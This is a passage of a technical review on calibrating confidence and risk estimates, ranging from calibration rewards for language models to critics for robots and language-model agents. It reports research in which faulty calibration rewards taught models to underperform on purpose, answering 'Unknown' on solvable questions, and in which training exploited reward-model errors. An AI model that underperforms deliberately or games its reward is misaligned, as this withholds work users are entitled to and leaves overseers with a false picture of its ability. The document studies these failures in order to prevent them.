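*CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that look up documents before answering, using a Brier-shaped penalty and a reward for declining to answer. Before the penalty is applied, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, so a guess with less than a 50% chance of being right scores below zero on average. The method improved calibration on the questions the models chose to answer.

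### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward affects only those after it. The confidence target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness and the share of correct answers in its group. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target.

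On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. RLCR had a similar ECE, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy. GRPO without calibration reached 60.4% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled.

Wang and colleagues did not find this loss of accuracy when they trained the same base model with a different algorithm. On their mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 65.3% accuracy, DCPO 64.7% and training for correctness alone 64.2%. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in mathematics and a slightly higher ECE elsewhere. So the conflict between accuracy and calibration probably depends on the details of training.

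Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, note that DCPO's reward also has a theoretical flaw. It is not a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability does not always earn the highest expected reward. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are correct, the model cannot tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a correct answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.85 minimizes the average distance from the target, but it implies a 15% risk of error when the true risk is 30%.

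### When wrong answers pay

A calibration reward can also teach a model to fail on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and earns 0 under RLCR. An honest attempt earns $p^2$, so it is always at least as good. If the Brier term has a weight of $k$, the honest attempt earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, the model does better to give up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering. Tan and colleagues prove that the weight must be at most 1. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and at a weight of 1 it makes giving up worthwhile below about 65%.

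They tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63 | 21 | 53 |
| With Brier term, weight 1 | 63 | 20 | 51 |
| With Brier term, weight 2 | 53 | 10 | 0 |
| With logarithmic term, weight 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The models sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a hard question that may be better than a confident wrong answer, but on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, they also did this on questions they could have solved. A faulty reward doesn't always have this effect, since the Brier term with a weight of 2 did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics set.

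Designers can also choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such scheme gives a model that states confidence $q$ a reward of $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas the Brier term lowers it by 0.04 in either case. In the tests, models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and those trained with schemes that penalize overconfidence more tended to be less so. But the scheme described here cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions to 33%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

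### Models that never try a low number

A model can learn to state low confidence only if it sometimes does so during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that the models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of them, even though many of the answers were wrong.

The training signal for a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 95% 99 times out of 100 and 30% once. Under the Brier term, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if the model said each equally often. The model resembles an agent that never revisits a route it once underrated, but the option it rarely tries is admitting its doubt.

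With RLCR, confidence stayed concentrated on a few values. Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The error had fallen on average, but the model was still poor at distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. It samples 50 answers to each question and labels each answer with the average of its correctness and the question's success rate. Each label appears equally often in training, but the model learns the reasoning only from correct answers. Starting RLCR from this model cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 outside it, and slightly raised accuracy. CalibSFT also helped the four other methods tested. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT gave an ECE of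 0.142 in mathematics, about the same as RLCR alone.

### What regularizers and bonuses do

An entropy bonus inflates the value of some states in a critic that counts future entropy, but it lowers a language model's token probabilities because it rewards randomness. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and four entropy weights, from −0.001 to 0.002. Without a bonus, training raised the token probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. A negative weight strengthened both effects, and positive weights reduced them.

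Rewarding entropy during training almost guarantees lower token probabilities, so the gap between right and wrong answers is more informative. These measurements do not show whether stated confidence would improve. The bonus need not reduce accuracy. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus to keep entropy near its initial level, accuracy on AIME24 ended higher than without the bonus.

Entropy also affects the variety of answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 answers per question from models before and after RLVR. The answers became less varied at every level of difficulty, and on hard questions the models often settled on a wrong answer. If confidence is measured by how often repeated attempts agree, a model would then appear confident in a mistake. Puri and colleagues countered this by rewarding a set of three different answers at once. Over 30 diagnoses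 per case, their model produced about eight distinct ones, compared with four from ordinary RLVR, but the first answer from their model was right less often (42% instead of 50%).

Most of the evidence on KL penalties, which discourage the model from departing from a reference model, concerns performance. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) varied the penalty's weight in training models to obey formatting constraints. A weight of 0.05 kept response quality at its original level, but the constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. The sweep did not measure confidence. *CARE-RFT* (2026) considers divergence penalties and calibration together, but the RLCR experiments used no KL penalty, so their gains do not depend on one. A KL penalty should keep confidence near that of the reference model, which helps little if the reference model already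 gives 95% confidence for almost every answer.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies count-based bonuses to language models. It estimates how familiar a piece of reasoning is by training a network to predict random coin flips, scored as +1 or −1, with new flips at each visit. After $n$ visits, the best prediction is the average of $n$ flips, and the square of that average has expected value $1/n$. The paper's method, MERCI, turns this into a bonus. Unlike the bonus for the agent that kept jumping over skulls, MERCI's is capped, so novelty can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer but never turn it into a reward.

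Adding MERCI to GRPO raised average accuracy on mathematics from 40.5% to 42.2%. On an unfamiliar set of database queries, the original model found a correct query within 16 attempts 94.6% of the time. GRPO lowered this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it only to 85.6%. Zhang and colleagues also say the bonus improved calibration, but their main results measure correctness, which does not establish that the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

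### Learned reward models

Maximization bias has a much closer counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where no program can check the answers. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model acts as a noisy critic, and training favours the answers it scores too highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this exploitation of the reward model's errors as the reason for adding a KL penalty.

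Ensembles of reward models offer another defence. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three models score a plain answer at 8 each and a strange one at 5, 10 and 12. The strange answer scores higher by the average, 9 to 8, but the plain one scores higher by the lowest score, 8 to 5, and by the average minus half the variance, 8 to 4.7.

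An ensemble works only if its models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles whose members differ from the start of pretraining are harder to exploit than those whose members differ only in the final stage of training. But even the more varied ensembles allowed some exploitation, because all the members shared certain errors.

Other work applies the same pessimism without a conventional ensemble of reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives rewards from several language models trained directly on preferences and uses the lowest one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses the worst reward consistent with the preference data, assuming that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Both approaches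 need the range of plausible rewards to include the true one. The same condition makes pessimism hard to guarantee in deep offline reinforcement learning.

These methods correct estimates of reward. When a separate ensemble predicts how harmful an answer is, the cautious choice is the *highest* estimate, as with cost critics. This helps only if at least one model in the ensemble detects the harm. Evidence from reward ensembles suggests that all the models would miss some of the same harms, and training could then favour answers that contain them.

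## Checking and recalibrating risk estimates against outcomes

Pessimistic margins make a risk estimate more cautious without measuring how wrong it was. Designers can instead measure the error by comparing the critic's predictions with how often failures followed, then adjust the predictions to match. This doesn't require knowing where the bias came from, but it does require enough failures to measure the error.

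### Scoring a critic's predictions

Suppose the delivery robot's critic predicts the chance of a fall before each of 1,000 trips, and it only ever gives three figures.

| Predicted risk | Trips | Falls | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 5% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A reliability diagram plots observed risk against predicted risk. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. All three of these points lie above it, so the critic underestimates risk at every level. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the trips gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

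$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.037.$$

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so an overcautious critic could have the same score. The totals show that this critic underestimated the risk overall, since it predicted 41 falls and the robot had 78.

The Brier score, the squared error used in calibration rewards for language models, averages 0.0675 over these trips. If the designers replace the three predictions with the observed rates, and those rates hold on later trips, ECE drops to 0, but the Brier score drops only to 0.0655. Most of the score remains because the critic's predictions don't identify which trips will end in a fall. A critic that predicted 7.8% for every trip would also have an ECE of 0, even though its predictions wouldn't distinguish dangerous trips from safe ones. Its Brier score would be 0.0719, worse than the original critic's.

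Histogram binning groups similar predictions and replaces each group's prediction with its observed rate. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the prediction rises. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, and a constant above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. Designers fit all three methods on data they kept out of the critic's training.

### Predicting safety from camera images

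*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested recalibration on three systems controlled using camera images. A simulated racing car has to stay on the track, a simulated cart has to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car has to stay in its lane. A predictor uses recent images to estimate the chance that the system will be safe a set number of frames later.

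Before calibration, the predictions were typically too extreme. In the plotted example, which looks 100 frames ahead for the racing car, the car was safe less often than predicted whenever the predicted chance of safety was above 50%, so the predictor understated the risk. Below 50%, it overstated the risk.

They tried several calibration methods and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The table shows the results for their simplest design, a network that predicts a probability directly from images.

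| System | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing car | 120 | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Physical car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Physical car | 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

For the cart, calibration reduced ECE at 30 frames from 0.739 to 0.006, but the starting figure is doubtful. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE on the same predictions, which would be 0.55 here, and the paper gives a Brier score of 0.19. Calibration helped less on the physical car, where it reduced another design's error at 60 frames only from 0.210 to 0.197.

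Mao and colleagues then bounded the remaining error with conformal prediction, a technique UNIQ also draws on. They drew many random samples from each group of predictions, measured the gap between predicted and observed safety in each sample, and chose a bound that covered 95% of the gaps. On test data, the bounds held 96% to 99% of the time. They averaged 0.09 for the racing car and 0.06 for the physical one. With a margin of 0.09, a predicted 95% chance of safety could mean a risk anywhere from 0 to 14%. The bound applies to a group's average, so an individual prediction can be much further off.

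Unfamiliar inputs caused larger errors. Some designs forecast future images and then use a second network to label them safe or unsafe. This network labelled 0.4% of unsafe images as safe when given normal racing-car images, and 53% when given badly distorted forecasts. Adapting the network to each image, without new labels, cut the 53% to 7%. The adaptation pushes the network towards confident answers that agree across altered copies of an image, which could make it overconfident. The tests measured the adapted network's accuracy but not its calibration.

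### Calibrating long-run values one step at a time

These methods compare predictions with outcomes, so checking a critic usually requires running complete episodes. Researchers measuring the bias of cost critics used between 100 and 1,000 episodes. In offline learning, the policy may never have run, so there may be no episodes of its own to check against.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one-step targets instead. They group states by predicted value and require the average target in each group to match the prediction:

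$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S) = v(s)\right].$$

The method uses rewards, but the equation has the same form for costs. Suppose a critic predicts a future cost of 2 for a group of states. Each step in the group costs 0.3 on average and leads to another state in the group, and the discount factor is 0.9. The average target is $0.3 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.1$, so the prediction is 0.1 too low by this test. The true value is $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$, so the actual error is 1, ten times larger. The method therefore repeats the correction, raising the prediction to 2.1, recalculating the targets, raising it to 2.19, and so on towards 3. After 22 rounds the remaining error is below 0.1.

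If another policy collected the data, the method gives more weight to transitions whose action the new policy favours, and combines these weights with a model of the targets. The average target is correct if either the weights or the model is correct.

With $B$ groups and $n$ transitions, van der Laan and Kallus prove that the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{(B/n)\log(n/B)}$, apart from errors in the weights and model and from stopping early. The proof does not require the critic to be able to represent the true values. A second theorem limits the error in the values themselves:

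$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\right).$$

$C$ is 1 if the calibration data match the states the policy visits in the long run, and it can be much larger if they don't. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, a calibration error of 0.1 means the value error can still be as large as 10. The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible relabelling of the critic's predictions. For example, relabelling can't separate a wet corridor from a dry one if the critic gives both the same value.

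In simulations, recalibration helped most when the rewards had changed since training. With only 100 recent transitions, it cut the mean squared error of the values by 37%. On the simulated robot Hopper, the version that van der Laan and Kallus recommend reduced Bellman calibration error by 21%. It did not change the overall one-step error and barely changed the error in the policy's estimated return. Two simpler versions sometimes made calibration worse.

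Jang and colleagues use a different regularity to deal with long horizons. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe for $t$ steps usually approaches

$$c\,\phi(s)\,q^t,$$

where $q$ is the same for every starting state and $\phi(s)$ is the state's relative safety. Their critic learns $q$ and $\phi$ from recorded transitions. Small errors in $q$ matter a great deal over long runs: $q^{1000}$ is 0.37 if $q$ is 0.999 and 0.61 if it is 0.9995. And because $\phi$ has no fixed scale, it becomes a probability only after someone has determined the constant $c$.

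### A certificate for the training data

Designers can also use a small labelled sample to prove a property of a dataset before training a policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) start with recorded trajectories that have no cost labels. They train a scoring network on comparisons of which of two short clips looks safer, then use it to rank whole trajectories. A labeller then judges only whether each of 200 randomly drawn trajectories exceeded its cost budget.

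The procedure first tests the top-scoring 15% of the dataset, which contains about 30 of the labelled trajectories. This selection passes if the test rejects, at a 10% error level, the hypothesis that more than 25% of it is unsafe. With 30 labels, at most 4 can be unsafe. After each pass, the procedure tries a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure. If the top 15% fails, it returns a selection without a certificate. A policy then learns by imitating the selected trajectories.

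The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%, whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the scoring network. In 2,000 repeated draws per setting, at most 7.8% of draws produced a false certificate. The 10% limit covers all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so a certificate is much weaker evidence on a dataset where few draws produce one. On the navigation task PointGoal2, where every selection was more than 25% unsafe, about 5% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. On PointGoal1, 65% of draws produced one, and only 7% of those were false.

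The certificate covers the training set, not the policy. Of 15 tasks, four earned a certificate and 12 produced policies within the cost budget. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the uncertified selection was unsafe, yet the policy's cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even when Haroon and Fleming cloned only trajectories known to be safe, the policy exceeded the budget on three tasks. Certified data helped another method, the constrained decision transformer, which exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data but stayed within budget in all 36 runs across the four certified tasks when trained on certified selections.

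The guarantee also fails if the labelled sample is not a random draw from the same dataset. Suppose half of a robot's selected trips were on wet days, and 60% of those were unsafe, compared with 10% of the dry-day trips, so 35% of the selection is unsafe. If a supervisor labels 30 trips, all from dry days, the selection passes the first test 82% of the time.

### How a policy can undo calibration

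A critic can be calibrated on average and still lead a policy to choose dangerous actions. Suppose it predicts that a robot has a 1% risk of falling in each of 100 corridors. The true risk is 0.5% in 95 of them and 10.5% in the other five. If the robot uses all the corridors equally often, it falls on 1% of trips, and the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration. But if the five dangerous corridors are shortcuts, a policy that maximizes reward while keeping predicted risk within 1% will use only those, and the robot will fall on 10.5% of trips.

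Recalibrating on the new trips would raise the prediction to 10.5% for all 100 corridors, because the critic does not distinguish between them. The robot would then avoid the 95 safe ones too. Designers can look for such errors by checking calibration separately for known hazards, such as wet floors, and for the actions the current policy prefers. To correct the errors, designers have to retrain the critic to distinguish the corridors.

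Conformal guarantees have the same weakness. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. *C-GRPO* (2026), which concerns language models, proves that when the distribution shifts, coverage falls by at most the largest change in the probability of any event. In the corridor example that change is 0.95, so a 90% guarantee would no longer ensure any coverage.

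The guarantee can still hold if the policy changes slowly. Before each update, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin by the size of the policy change times a constant that measures how strongly other agents react to that change. This requires a reliable value for the constant. Other methods reweight the old data to resemble data from the new policy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities needed for this are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems, such as those with camera images. Its own method starts from a policy already known to be safe.

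### When failures are rare

Calibration needs failures, and a system that is nearly safe produces few. For $n$ independent trips without a fall, the equation behind the unfamiliar route's 95% upper bound becomes $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\log 0.05$ is about −3, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 trips without a fall, a risk of 3% per trip is still plausible, and after 1,000 a risk of 0.3% is. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 trips without a fall. If it falls once in $n$ trips, the upper bound on the risk rises to about $4.7/n$, and the robot needs about 47,000 trips. Even a robot whose true risk is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a fall.

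The same limit applies within each group of a reliability diagram. If 1,000 safe trips are split into ten equal groups, the upper bound on risk in each group is 3%, too high to confirm a prediction of 0.1%. ECE does little to reveal this problem. If one trip in a thousand ends in a fall, a critic that always predicts zero risk has an ECE of 0.001, even though it predicts none of the falls.

Mao and colleagues worked mainly in simulation, partly because real driving data contain few safety violations. Simulation can supply more failures, but predictions calibrated on them match reality only as far as the simulator does.

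### When a correct warning does harm

Even an accurate prediction of failure helps only if acting on it improves the outcome. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents on multi-step tasks. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, close to a perfect ranking.

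When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning message. It could do this up to three times per task. The tests covered each intervention with and without temperature scaling of the critic. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the critic and with the best of these four combinations.

| Tasks | Agent | Without critic | With critic |
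|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

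The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it badly hurt MiniMax. Temperature scaling cut the critic's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.245 to 0.136 for Qwen and from 0.355 to 0.150 for GLM but did not change this pattern.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

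$$pr - (1-p)d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold is 82%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. They recommend running such a pilot before deployment. But an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks, which gives a rough estimate of $d$ at best.

A better critic would have helped little, because intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always keeping the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

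The timing of interventions mattered more. On HotPotQA, all the observed harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, in runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. The agent often dropped a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered further interventions.
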